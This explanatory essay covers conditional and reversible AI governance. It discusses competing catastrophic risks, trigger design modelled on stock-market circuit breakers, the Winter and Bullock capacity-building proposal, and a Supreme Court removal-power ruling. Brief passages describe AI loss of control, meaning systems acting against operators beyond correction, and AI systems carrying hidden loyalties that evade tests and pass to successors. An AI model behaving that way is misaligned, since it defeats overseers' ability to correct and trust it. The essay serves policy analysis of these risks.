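# Conditional and reversible AI governance under competing catastrophic risks

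## Competing threats and the parts of a conditional policy

Conditional and reversible AI governance is an approach to regulating advanced artificial intelligence in which the strictness of a measure follows the evidence. A conditional policy tightens or loosens when a stated condition comes true. A reversible policy is one that a government or company can undo at tolerable cost, with its earlier choices still open. Measures and proposals of this kind already exist at several levels. AI developers promise to pause if a model turns out to be dangerous, legislators draft emergency shutdown powers, and governments license the export of chips. Some researchers want states to prepare a halt, meaning a coordinated stop to frontier AI development across companies and countries. (Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.)

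People who study advanced AI fear several different catastrophes and disagree about which is most likely. A measure against one catastrophe can also make another more likely. No government knows which danger will dominate, so a policy that can be changed later has an advantage over a permanent one.

### Four threats that pull against each other

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably stop or correct them. Misuse here means that a small group uses AI to carry out an attack that once took the resources of a state, such as releasing a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. Power concentration means that a small group gains lasting, unaccountable power by controlling advanced AI. The remaining threat comes from a rival state. A country may fall so far behind in AI that the rival can defeat or coerce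 it, or the contest between them may end in war.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, use a similar list: loss of control, misuse, war between great powers, and authoritarian "lock-in". Lock-in is broader than power concentration because it covers any harmful values or conditions that become permanent. Their list has no separate entry for a country that loses to a rival without a war. They regard loss of control as the default outcome once AI substantially surpasses humans in all strategically relevant activities. Someone who expects engineers to keep such systems obedient will rank the dangers differently.

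Three measures illustrate the conflict. In a single government project, the state puts frontier development into one programme that it controls. In an open release, a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. In a one-country pause, one state stops its own developers while those in other countries continue.

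| Measure | Loss of control | Misuse by small groups | Power concentration | Rival state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One government project | Disputed: central safeguards, but a race abroad | Lower | Higher | Lower risk of defeat, higher risk of war |
| Open release of weights | Disputed: more outside study, but no recall | Higher | Lower | Higher: the rival gets the model too |
| Pause by one country alone | Lower only if others stay behind | Little change | Lower at home, perhaps higher abroad | Higher risk of defeat |

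Several of these directions are debatable. Barnett and Scher compared four trajectories and rated a US national project as low risk for misuse but high risk for loss of control, war and lock-in. Central command lets a government apply safeguards everywhere at once and limits who has access to the models, but they warn of an arms race and the chance of an authoritarian power grab. The ratings are their own judgement, from May 2025, and they openly prefer an international halt. On loss of control, a supporter of the national project could fairly reply that a single programme with a long lead has time to stop and repair a faulty model, while a company with competitors close behind may feel that it does not. The strength of this reply depends largely on the length of the lead, and Barnett and Scher list how to measure it as an open research question.

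They are blunter about open release, which they expect to drastically increase the danger from malicious actors if the models are highly capable, for instance by helping with the development of biological weapons. Yet of the three measures, open release does the most against power concentration, because a would-be ruler cannot monopolize a model that everybody has. This protection is incomplete, since whoever owns the most chips can still run the most copies. It is also permanent, because a developer cannot recall downloaded weights the way it can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers.

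In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explains why one actor's caution tends to achieve little. Caution can help if the actor is about to build a new technology that could cause a catastrophic accident, but only if less careful actors don't build it instead. He thinks one actor's caution does almost nothing against a technology that lets small groups cause mass destruction.

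### Too few hands or too many

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain why command of advanced AI is dangerous even when the AI works exactly as its operators intend. Anyone who wants to seize a state has always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep the offices running, and enough of the public to go along. Each of these people can refuse, and their refusal protects a country even after its laws have failed. If AI systems could plan the operation, break into opposing networks, design weapons, run an administration and eventually control military machines, the plotters would need little beyond the AI's obedience, and a handful of people, or even one, could do what used to take thousands.

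They describe several routes to this. A head of state could fill the army and the civil service with AI systems openly loyal to him. An insider at an AI developer could build a secret loyalty into its systems that tests fail to find, and those systems could pass it on to successors they help build. Or a few leaders could keep for themselves a model far stronger than any their opponents can use.

This argument is a forecast about capabilities, and no AI-enabled coup has occurred to support it. It is weaker if several rival groups hold comparable systems, or if human soldiers and police remain necessary for longer than expected. But it is hard to set aside, because the reliable obedience that engineers build into AI to lower the risk of loss of control is also what a usurper needs. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to build systems that refuse to assist a coup, auditors to search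 for hidden loyalties, and several independent bodies to share access to the strongest capabilities.

Bostrom starts from the opposite worry, that destructive power may spread too widely. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His main thought experiment is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. In reality, physics makes nuclear bombs hard to build, which he attributes to luck.

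The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that, if technological development continues, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and the world cannot reliably solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. Human motives also vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident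 that it is false.

If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, stopping the few people who would use an easily made weapon of mass destruction requires policing that no state has had. Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software classifies what each wearer is doing, and officers review whatever looks suspicious. He estimates that running this worldwide would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Surveillance would not settle conflicts between states. Bostrom thinks that would take global governance strong enough to bind great powers, and he lists AI among the technologies that might create such a conflict.

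Bostrom acknowledges that despotic regimes could use this machinery to protect themselves from rebellion, and that an intolerant majority could use it to force its views on everyone else. A world government would be a single point of failure, because if a pernicious ideology or a special interest captured it, the incumbents might never allow an experiment that could reveal a better way. A state could build the surveillance system and leave it mostly switched off, but Bostrom calls that "turnkey totalitarianism" and counts it as a risk even if nobody intends to activate it. He does not conclude that the system would necessarily make tyranny more likely, because a careful project begun in a calm period might forestall a cruder one that a frightened government would start in a crisis.

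Anyone who takes both arguments seriously has no safe default. Bostrom starts from the opposite concern to Davidson and colleagues but proposes a similar remedy. He suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the surveillance system can operate, and showing each decision-maker only the information they legitimately need. Davidson and colleagues want several bodies to share access to powerful AI. It is unknown how well either arrangement would withstand a determined leader, and Bostrom acknowledges this about his own.

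### Trigger, action, holder, release condition, check

A conditional policy has five parts, which determine how it works and how it can go wrong. The trigger is the event, measurement or finding that permits or requires someone to tighten the measure. The action is what then happens, such as an inspection, a ban on sales or the shutdown of a data centre. The holder is the person or body that decides whether events have met the trigger or the release condition. The release condition is the event, measurement, finding or date that permits or requires the holder to loosen or end the measure. The check on the holder, such as a court, a legislature, a duty to give public reasons or a second signature, is meant to prevent capture. Capture is the use of a power to serve its holder, or those who influence the holder, instead of the purpose for which lawmakers granted it.

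The market-wide trading halt, or "circuit breaker", on US stock exchanges is an everyday policy with all five parts. Its trigger is a fall in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from the previous day's close. A fall of 7 per cent is Level 1, 13 per cent is Level 2 and 20 per cent is Level 3. The action is to stop trading in shares and share options across the country. According to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), a Level 1 or Level 2 fall stops trading for at least 15 minutes, and a Level 3 fall stops it for the rest of the trading day. Levels 1 and 2 can each stop trading only once a day, between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. On 9 March 2020, the index fell 7 per cent less than five minutes into the session, and trading stopped for 15 minutes (Morris, *Wall Street circuit breakers*, 2020).

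Each exchange is the holder, but it has little to decide because the index has either crossed the threshold or not. The release condition is mostly the passage of a set time. Reopening involves some judgement, because the firms that manage trading in NYSE-listed shares can run the reopening auction by hand if conditions require it, and trading in those shares may then resume after the fifteen-minute mark. The check is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. An exchange must file any change to the rule with the SEC, and even if the change takes effect on filing, the SEC has 60 days to suspend it.

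A release condition can be weakened unintentionally, as longer opening hours would have weakened a rule for halting trading on exchanges. In a September 2026 filing, the exchange MIAX Pearl (2026) told the SEC that several exchanges planned to open overnight sessions on 6 December, starting at 9 p.m. The existing rule stopped trading after a 20 per cent fall "for the remainder of the trading day". With overnight sessions, trading would have restarted that same evening, and investors would have lost most of the time the rule gave them to work out what had happened. The exchanges agreed to keep the thresholds but bar trading until 4:00 a.m. on the following trading day.

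The trading halt is both conditional and reversible, which makes the two properties easy to confuse, but a policy can have one without the other. A law that forbids the training of new frontier models for six months from a fixed date, whatever the evidence shows, is not conditional. It is still reversible, because the legislature can repeal it at any time. If a developer promises to publish its model's weights if a foreign competitor publishes first, the promise is conditional, but nobody can undo the release once the developer has published the weights.

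A policy that can be reversed in law may also be harder to reverse in practice. A government can lift a pause quickly, but it cannot recover the lead that its developers lost during the pause. A parliament can pass a statute to dissolve a national AI project, but this works only if the people who control the project's systems still obey the law.

### False alarms and missed warnings

A trigger can raise a false alarm by operating when there is no danger, or miss a warning by operating too late or not at all when the danger is real. Lowering its threshold reduces missed warnings but increases false alarms, so the right threshold depends on how much harm each mistake does. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *C* the harm from tightening needlessly, and *H* the extra harm from failing to tighten in time. Tightening does less harm on average when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently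 *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*). If a missed warning does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, tightening is the better choice at any probability above 1 per cent.

Bostrom illustrates that arithmetic by predicting, without recommending, how a frightened public would react after an easily made bomb had destroyed a few great cities. He expects people would support a policy that jailed a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. When *H* is the loss of civilisation, the formula seems to justify acting on the faintest suspicion, but only while *C* stays small. The conflicts between the four threats give reason to doubt that it will. A needless national AI project could end in a coup, and a needless one-country pause could end in defeat, either of which would make *C* catastrophic too. Reversibility matters to the choice of a trigger mainly because a measure that the holder can undo quickly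 keeps *C* down.

The trading halt has failed in both directions. The exchanges adopted it in 1988 and first used it on 27 October 1997. SEC staff reported that the Dow Jones index was down 350 points at 2:36 p.m., which stopped trading for half an hour. When trading resumed, the decline quickly reached 550 points, which ended the session 30 minutes early. Yet the SEC later testified that the markets had been working efficiently that day, with no threat of an imminent breakdown.

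The trigger had become outdated. According to the Los Angeles Times (1997), the original thresholds of 250 and 400 points had equalled 14.3 and 22.8 per cent of the Dow. The exchanges had since raised them to 350 and 550 points, but the market had risen so much that these equalled only 4.5 and 7.12 per cent. The trigger was now about three times as sensitive, even though every revision had raised the thresholds to make it less sensitive.

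Regulators then raised the thresholds and switched to percentages, and the trigger became too insensitive. According to the SEC, the thresholds were then 10, 20 and 30 per cent, and trading did not halt during the severe market disruption of 6 May 2010. *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility*, by the law firm Cooley, gives that failure as the reason for the present, lower thresholds, which the SEC approved in 2012.

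Exchanges could learn this way because each error lost them only hours of trading. A late warning about AI may leave no one able to adjust the threshold. Bostrom argues that states can take decades to agree on a response and that a government would need years to build a reliable surveillance system, while the time between clear evidence of a danger and the need for protection could be short. For some kinds of misuse he puts it at hours or days, and says it could even be negative. Even a perfectly accurate trigger is useless if the action takes longer than the warning allows. As an example of slow agreement, he cites the Cold War, when decades of effort produced only limited disarmament even though both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real possibility. A more frightening technology might produce more agreement, but he calls that shaky ground.

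### Who or what sets the measure off

An automatic trigger operates when a measurement crosses a set threshold, while a discretionary trigger operates when its holder judges that it should. Exchanges use both. One exchange's filing on the US government's GovInfo site lists its general authority to halt trading in one rule and the market-wide circuit breakers in another. Circuit breakers can rely on a fall in an index, which is easy to measure, but an exchange may also have to deal with a failing computer system or another event that no percentage threshold covers.

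In AI governance, the nearest equivalent to a percentage fall is the compute threshold, which is the amount of computation, or the cost of that computation, above which a rule applies to a model. The usual measure is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. This measure is practical because a developer can estimate it before training starts, an inspector can compare it with records of chips and electricity, and nobody has to decide beforehand what counts as a dangerous ability.

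Training computation is only a proxy for capability, and the relation between them changes. As engineers find more efficient methods, a model below the threshold can match an older one above it. As chips become cheaper, unremarkable models cross the threshold, much as an ordinary bad day on the stock market crossed the fixed point thresholds for halting trading in 1997. A developer can also improve results by using more computation when people run the model, which a count of training operations leaves out. Barnett and Scher observe that frontier training currently takes many thousands of advanced chips, which makes projects visible to outsiders, but they warn that this could change.

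A discretionary trigger avoids some of these failures because the holder can read test results, listen to experts and notice what the drafters of the rule did not foresee. It is also slower, and anyone with money at stake can lobby the holder. Worse, a holder with wide discretion can use the power against a company it dislikes for unrelated reasons. An automatic trigger removes that temptation when the rule is applied, but it can still influence whoever sets the threshold or later changes it.

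A policy can combine automatic triggers with decisions by officials. Crossing a compute threshold might automatically oblige a developer to submit a model for testing, which does little harm if it proves unnecessary, while a ban on using the model would require a finding by named officials and leave the developer a right of appeal. The appeal has to be quick, because if a court takes two years to hear it, the officials have in practice imposed a two-year ban, whatever release condition the statute contains.

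## Building the power to regulate without yet using it

A government cannot tighten a measure it has no means of carrying out. If a test shows that a model is dangerous, officials can act within days only if the government has already hired people who understand the result, secured a legal right to see it and obtained the authority to respond. These preparations give the government an option, meaning the legal, technical and institutional ability to take a measure later, without a duty to take it.

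In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research institute, urge democratic governments to build as many options as they can while holding back from heavy regulation for now. They start from four assumptions, which LawAI (2026) repeated in its post announcing the essay:

1. Developers may well build transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that causes a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
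2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how best to handle them.
3. A technology with such large civilian and military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so society "cannot afford to wait until transformative capabilities have actually been developed".

The proposal depends most on the fourth assumption. If a government could assemble a competent regulator in a month, it would lose little by waiting until the danger was clear.

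### Between laissez-faire and strict precaution

Adam Thierer and other libertarian writers want "permissionless innovation", in which government enforces existing laws and encourages voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock share some of the libertarians' distrust of regulators. They think overregulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that cheap nuclear energy could have prevented. But they point out that nobody would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons freely. If AI becomes as important to armies as nuclear fission, no government will leave it unregulated, and an unprepared one will regulate harshly or incompetently. In their view, laissez-faire appeals mainly to people who privately doubt that AI will become so powerful.

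At its strictest, the precautionary principle forbids any activity that might endanger the public until someone proves it safe. Winter and Bullock object that such a rule ignores the harm regulation can do. Some scholars reply that a loss as large as human extinction outweighs any finite benefit, however unlikely the loss. Winter and Bullock answer that advanced AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so the benefits could be just as vast, and that authoritarian states would continue the research anyway. Because these arguments don't settle the question, they rely on a rule of thumb that new technologies have usually, though not always, benefited society in the long run. That record is weak evidence about AI, which might be unlike earlier technologies and could still be what Bostrom calls a black ball, an invention that by default destroys the civilization that creates it.

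Their better argument against writing detailed rules early is that governments predict technology badly. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated home taping. The personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost immediately. Regulations also tend to stay in place after the reasons for them have gone.

The proposal is "radical" because it calls for governments to put almost unlimited money, effort and political capital into preparation, even if the money for any one measure has a 95 per cent chance of being wasted. The only downside it treats as serious is harm to innovation. This leaves out the harm done if somebody later misuses a power, which the proposal discusses separately as an objection.

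### What governments would build

The first step in building the power to regulate is gathering information. Winter and Bullock distinguish transparency requirements, which make companies publish information, from reporting requirements, which make them give it to a government agency. Two state laws, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act, consist mainly of transparency requirements. Both require frontier developers to publish a document describing how they handle safety and security, much like the ones developers were already publishing voluntarily. The laws therefore make information available but restrict little. Academics and campaigners can examine what a company publishes, but publication is unsuitable for trade secrets or details that would help an attacker.

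An agency can receive those details in confidence. Winter and Bullock think it should be a federal agency, because states generally lack the means to handle such material securely. The Biden administration proposed a rule requiring developers of the most advanced systems to report their internal safety tests and their protections for model weights to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes but did not oppose the basic idea. Some conservatives objected that the rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president emergency powers over industry. The government dropped the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Once reporting works, Winter and Bullock would add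 audits, in which someone outside the company checks whether its safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it.

Employees may know things that a company leaves out of its reports. SB 53 forbids retaliation against those who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address such risks, so an engineer who discovers a danger while doing other work isn't protected. California's general law protects employees who report a breach of the law, but a dangerous model may not break any law. Winter and Bullock cite Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities. A company could probably have legally released a similar model to the public without warning. Winter and Bullock support the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill that would cover disclosures of "substantial and specific" dangers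 even if nobody has broken a law.

A government also needs people who can test models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this work. Winter and Bullock want Congress to establish it in statute, fund it and widen its mandate. They consider hiring the most important task, because AI companies can pay many times a government salary. The UK gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times CAISI's funding, and they consider even that far too little. One of their cheaper ideas is a reserve corps of experts from private companies whom the government could call in during an emergency.

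Security standards protect a government's option to regulate later. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights, the developer's government can no longer delay the model's use or withdraw it. Winter and Bullock propose detailed voluntary standards, with compliance as a condition of federal grants and contracts. The Department of Defense already includes a similar condition in its contracts.

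Winter and Bullock also want agencies rather than legislatures to define which models a law covers, because an agency can revise a definition more quickly. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have set a training-cost threshold of $100 million in statute. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent under $6 million on the final training run of the base model for a leading system. Updatable definitions give agencies more discretion, so Winter and Bullock would limit the scope of what legislatures delegate.

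### Leaving state law in place

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. In June 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state laws regulating AI, as part of a budget bill. A later version would have lasted five years and applied only to states that accepted certain federal broadband funds. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Winter and Bullock want federal rules to replace many state ones eventually, because developers serve the whole country and differing state rules add cost. But they object to preempting state law before Congress has decided on a federal approach. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so it would be unlikely to repeal a broad moratorium or to fill the gap with rules of its own. Such a moratorium would have eliminated SB 53 and the RAISE Act without replacing them. They say the United States has never preempted nearly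 all state law on an emerging technology before deciding its own approach. Even when Congress deregulated air fares, it set the policy and preempted state law in the same act, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978.

Winter and Bullock would have Congress preempt state law one subject at a time. For example, a single bill could replace state transparency requirements with federal ones, and states could still regulate everything else. This keeps more choices open than a moratorium, but companies would have to comply with different state laws while Congress deliberates. In April 2026 Winter and Bullock called that burden almost purely hypothetical, because frontier development was then almost entirely unregulated. Their argument becomes weaker as states pass more conflicting laws.

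### Why an open choice is worth something

In the 1970s, economists studying irreversible decisions explained the value of waiting. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to build on a natural area. An owner who preserves the area can still build later, but one who builds cannot restore it after learning that it was precious. They showed that a calculation based only on today's average expectations leaves out the value of being able to respond to what one learns. Claude Henry reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974) and called it the "irreversibility effect". Both results mean that an irreversible project has to do better than break even on average.

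In the simplest model, let *L*(*a*, *s*) be the loss from action *a* if the true state of the world is *s*. Someone who must choose now faces an average loss of at least min E[*L*(*a*, *s*)], the lowest for any single action. Someone who can wait until the state is known, and still has every action available, can choose the best action in each state, so their average loss is E[min *L*(*a*, *s*)]. This is never larger than the first amount, and the difference is the most extra loss worth accepting to be able to wait and learn.

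When harm is uncertain, irreversibility can be a reason either to delay regulation or to act early, as Robert Pindyck showed in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000). A company that installs equipment to reduce pollution cannot recover the money if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait, but pollution can also stay in the environment for centuries, which is a reason to act early. The right timing depends on whether the spending or the pollution is harder to reverse and how quickly the uncertainty will be resolved.

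Restricting AI can permanently end a country's lead and create an agency that remains after it is no longer needed, but the release of a model's weights or a serious loss of control can be just as permanent. Option theory alone therefore does not support Winter and Bullock's advice to regulate lightly at first. That advice also depends on early restrictions being harder to undo than the damage done while governments prepare.

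### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to show what the case for an option depends on. Suppose that either loss of control or power concentration will turn out to be the dominant danger, and nobody yet knows which. Permanently restricting AI development loses 20 units if loss of control dominates and 60 if power concentration does, because whoever enforces the restriction controls the technology. Never restricting loses 100 units if loss of control dominates and 10 if power concentration does. Building the option to restrict later loses 2 units, and lets the government restrict only if it receives a warning that loss of control dominates.

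| Policy | Loss of control dominates | Power concentration dominates | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent restriction | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Never restricting | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Option with a perfect warning | 22 | 12 | 17 |
| Option with an 80% accurate warning | 38 | 22 | 30 |

With a perfect warning, the government always picks the better action, so it loses 20 or 10, plus the 2 it spent. If the warning is right 80 per cent of the time in either case, the government wrongly leaves AI unrestricted in a fifth of the cases where loss of control dominates, and its average loss in those cases is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 36. If power concentration dominates, the average loss is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20. Adding the 2 it spent gives 38 and 22, which average 30 at even odds, still 10 less than the loss from permanent restriction. At those odds, the option has a lower average loss than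 permanent restriction as long as the warning is right more than about 65 per cent of the time.

If a correct warning about loss of control comes too late to help, the government loses 100 instead of 20. It receives correct warnings of this kind in 40 per cent of all cases, so if a share *f* of them come too late, the average loss rises by 0.4 × 80 × *f*, or 32*f*. When *f* is above about 31 per cent, this increase exceeds the option's margin of 10 over permanent restriction, and permanent restriction becomes the better choice.

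Capture can also eliminate the option's advantage over permanent restriction. Suppose capture has probability *c* and causes a loss of 80 on top of the 2 already spent. The average loss is then 30(1 − *c*) + 82*c*, which exceeds 40 when *c* is above 19 per cent. If a fifth of the correct warnings come too late and the chance of capture is one in ten, the option loses about 41, slightly more than permanent restriction, although neither failure alone would be enough to make it worse.

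The option also loses its value if the government is already fairly sure which danger dominates. With these losses, restriction is the better action whenever the chance that loss of control dominates is above about 38 per cent. Suppose that this chance is 90 per cent before any warning. If an 80 per cent accurate system then signals that power concentration is the real danger, the chance falls only to 69 per cent, and the government should still restrict. Permanent restriction loses 24 on average, and the option loses 26 because it adds a loss of 2 for information that does not change the decision. With an 80 per cent accurate warning, the option is the best of the three policies only when the chance that loss of control dominates is between about 16 and 68 per cent.

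The example leaves out a lot, including rival states and the option of partial restrictions. But it helps separate three disagreements with Winter and Bullock, over how likely capture is, whether warnings would come in time, and how uncertain the situation is.

### Whether a power once built stays unused

Winter and Bullock acknowledge that officials who have new powers may start to see a need for them where none exists. They cannot promise that nobody will abuse these powers, but they think it shortsighted to prevent overregulation by keeping regulators incompetent. They add that the measures they list, which are reporting duties, whistleblower protection, testing and hiring, give officials little power to coerce anyone.

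They do not propose wider emergency powers like those in the Defense Production Act, because they worry that a government might use its capacity to entrench itself or punish opponents. Such powers were long central to thinking about AI catastrophes. They cite the government's 2026 dispute with Anthropic as a case in which it appeared to abuse powers that one might want it to have in a real emergency. They would also require governments to use only "law-following" AI systems. Standards bodies would test whether a system refuses illegal orders, and a statute would forbid officials to use systems that fail. Davidson and colleagues want something similar from developers as a defence against coups. Both proposals work only while somebody independent of the leadership runs the tests and enforces the results.

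In the example, this restraint keeps *c* low, because a laboratory that tests models cannot close a company. But good information also makes later intervention easier, whether its motive is sound or corrupt, so the chance of capture depends on the powers Congress adds later as well as on this list.

Winter and Bullock face a related complaint that flexibility weakens democracy. An agency can move faster if Congress excuses it from consulting the public before it makes a rule, but the public then loses its say. They answer that an unprepared government is worse for democracy. A government surprised by a dangerous system might put all advanced AI work into a secret national project, as the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts.

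### Whether the warning comes in time

If Congress leaves out emergency powers and has to pass a new law after the warning arrives, the government will know about the danger but still be unable to stop it. Winter and Bullock use the 27 bills of 2023 to argue against early preemption, but those bills are equally good evidence that Congress might not act in time. A narrower list of powers lowers the chance of capture but raises the share of warnings that come too late. Winter and Bullock do suggest conditional rules, which would let Congress grant a power in advance and keep it inactive, but their list of measures does not include a rule that would stop a dangerous model.

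They reply that lateness is the reason to start now. Because capacity takes years to build, a government that waits for unmistakable evidence will probably miss the period when a moderate response could work. They add that a well-informed government can respond less harshly in an emergency. Both points are convincing arguments against doing nothing, but they are less convincing against someone who wants restrictions today, because this critic doubts that the warning will come at all.

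Winter and Bullock give some evidence for that doubt, noting that even developers may not know what their systems can do and that institutions tend to misjudge exponential growth. The International Energy Agency, for instance, underestimated solar power for over a decade despite having data and expertise. It predicted that growth would level off or fall while the industry grew at roughly 25 per cent a year. More staff and better reports would make warnings about AI more accurate, but officials could still mistake an exponential trend for a temporary one.

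### Whether it suits the companies

AI companies have reason to like a strategy that postpones restrictions and requires paperwork in the meantime. Winter and Bullock say the burden on companies would be negligible. OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed a larger role for government testing, and some leading companies have asked for auditing requirements. A critic could conclude that the companies support preparation because it delays regulation. If their profits and political influence grow during the delay, the government may find its power to regulate much harder to use than it was to build.

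Winter and Bullock do not trust companies to regulate themselves. For-profit companies put their shareholders first, they write, and attempts to change this through clever corporate structures have so far failed spectacularly. An industry body may write excellent standards, but it has no legal authority to make companies follow them. They saw no realistic chance that a treaty banning frontier development or a moratorium on data centres would become law soon, so they argue that supporters of such measures should also back capacity-building while they continue to campaign for more.

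This works if the two efforts don't compete, which is uncertain. Winter and Bullock point out that Congress usually packages preemption with a federal law on the same subject, so a company could support a mild federal transparency law hoping that the same bill would block stricter state laws. Winter and Bullock's rule of preempting only the subject that Congress has just regulated would guard against this if Congress followed it.

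Some critics would remain unpersuaded even if no company had anything to gain. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that loss of control will dominate fits the last case of the worked example, where better warnings change nothing and a government should restrict at once. Winter and Bullock's case starts from profound uncertainty, so their only reply to this person is political realism.

### Congress, the White House and *Trump v. Slaughter*

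Winter and Bullock's main safeguard against misuse is oversight by elected politicians, which in the United States means Congress and the White House. Ten weeks after the essay's date, the Supreme Court shifted the balance between them.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer-protection law. The 1914 law that created it allowed the president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two remaining Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these, telling them that keeping them in office did not fit his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), that the restriction on removal was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the FTC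 exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies in federal court, and that the president must be able to dismiss at will anyone who exercises that power on his behalf. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, its 1935 decision upholding the same restriction.

A new AI regulator that made rules and punished companies would almost certainly fall under the same principle. Congress could still require that its members come from both parties, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor observed in dissent that a president can defeat such a requirement by dismissing every member from the other party. The dismissals of March 2025 left the FTC with only two commissioners, both Republicans.

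The ruling is consistent with one of the essay's aims, that agencies should answer to elected officials. Roberts argued that voters can punish bad decisions only if they know who is responsible. Legal independence also has not always kept private interests out of agencies. Justice Neil Gorsuch recalled in a concurring opinion that William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, seems to have owed his post mainly to party loyalty and had close ties to timber companies that had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation. Letting presidents dismiss such commissioners may reduce capture by industry.

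White House oversight cannot protect against capture by the president. Gorsuch described how a president might now coordinate several agencies against a company he dislikes. If the company survives one agency's investigation, another can outlaw one of its long-standing practices, and a third can bring a case before its own judges. An AI company would be exposed in the same way if its own president had criticised the government. The Supreme Court gave no figure for this danger, but anyone who thought the chance of capture was safely below 19 per cent because commissioners had secure terms can no longer rely on that reason.

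The ruling also affects how easily Congress can take a power back. Congress can delegate a power by a simple majority, but a president who wants to keep it can veto its withdrawal, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Gorsuch called this problem a ratchet. Roberts's opinion also recalled that in 1983 the Court rejected the "legislative veto", which Congress had used in nearly 300 provisions to cancel executive actions without passing a new law. Congress still controls the budget, and it can attach a sunset clause, which ends a measure on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. A sunset clause works against the ratchet because a president cannot preserve an expiring power with a veto. Winter and Bullock's proposals would be easier to reverse if they included one.

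Gorsuch wanted courts to go further and limit how much lawmaking power Congress may delegate to agencies. No other justice joined his opinion. If the Court later adopted his view, it would restrict presidents, but it could also strike down the updatable definitions the essay relies on.

Less has changed for the bodies that Winter and Bullock would strengthen first. CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security are both in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president could always dismiss. The larger worry is staffing. When Bullock (2026) restated the proposal in the newsletter AI Frontiers a week after the ruling, a reader objected that a politicised regulator would find it very difficult to build an expert staff. *Trump v. Slaughter* dealt with the heads of agencies and did not remove the protections of career officials. But the administrative law scholar Gillian Metzger told The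 Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of its language was exceptionally broad, and the newspaper reported that the ruling could give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees. Gorsuch also cited a separate 2026 rule that weakens job protection for tens of thousands of posts. An expert who expects to lose her job over an unwelcome test result has less reason to leave a company for the government, or to report the result once there.

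The Court left some room for a protected testing body. It repeated an earlier distinction between enforcing the law and exercising powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely assist Congress. It also suggested that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, may be a special case because it descends from the early national banks. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the Court ruled against the president the same day over his dismissal of a Federal Reserve official. An AI regulator has no comparable history, but a body that only tests models and publishes its findings might qualify as investigative. Congress could then give its members secure terms and leave the decision to restrict a model with an official whom the president can dismiss. If that official ignored a warning, or acted without one, the public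 could at least see this. The Court did not decide whether such a body could keep its protection, and the argument for protection would weaken if the body's findings legally obliged the government to act.

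## Developers' promises to pause, and the pauses of 2026

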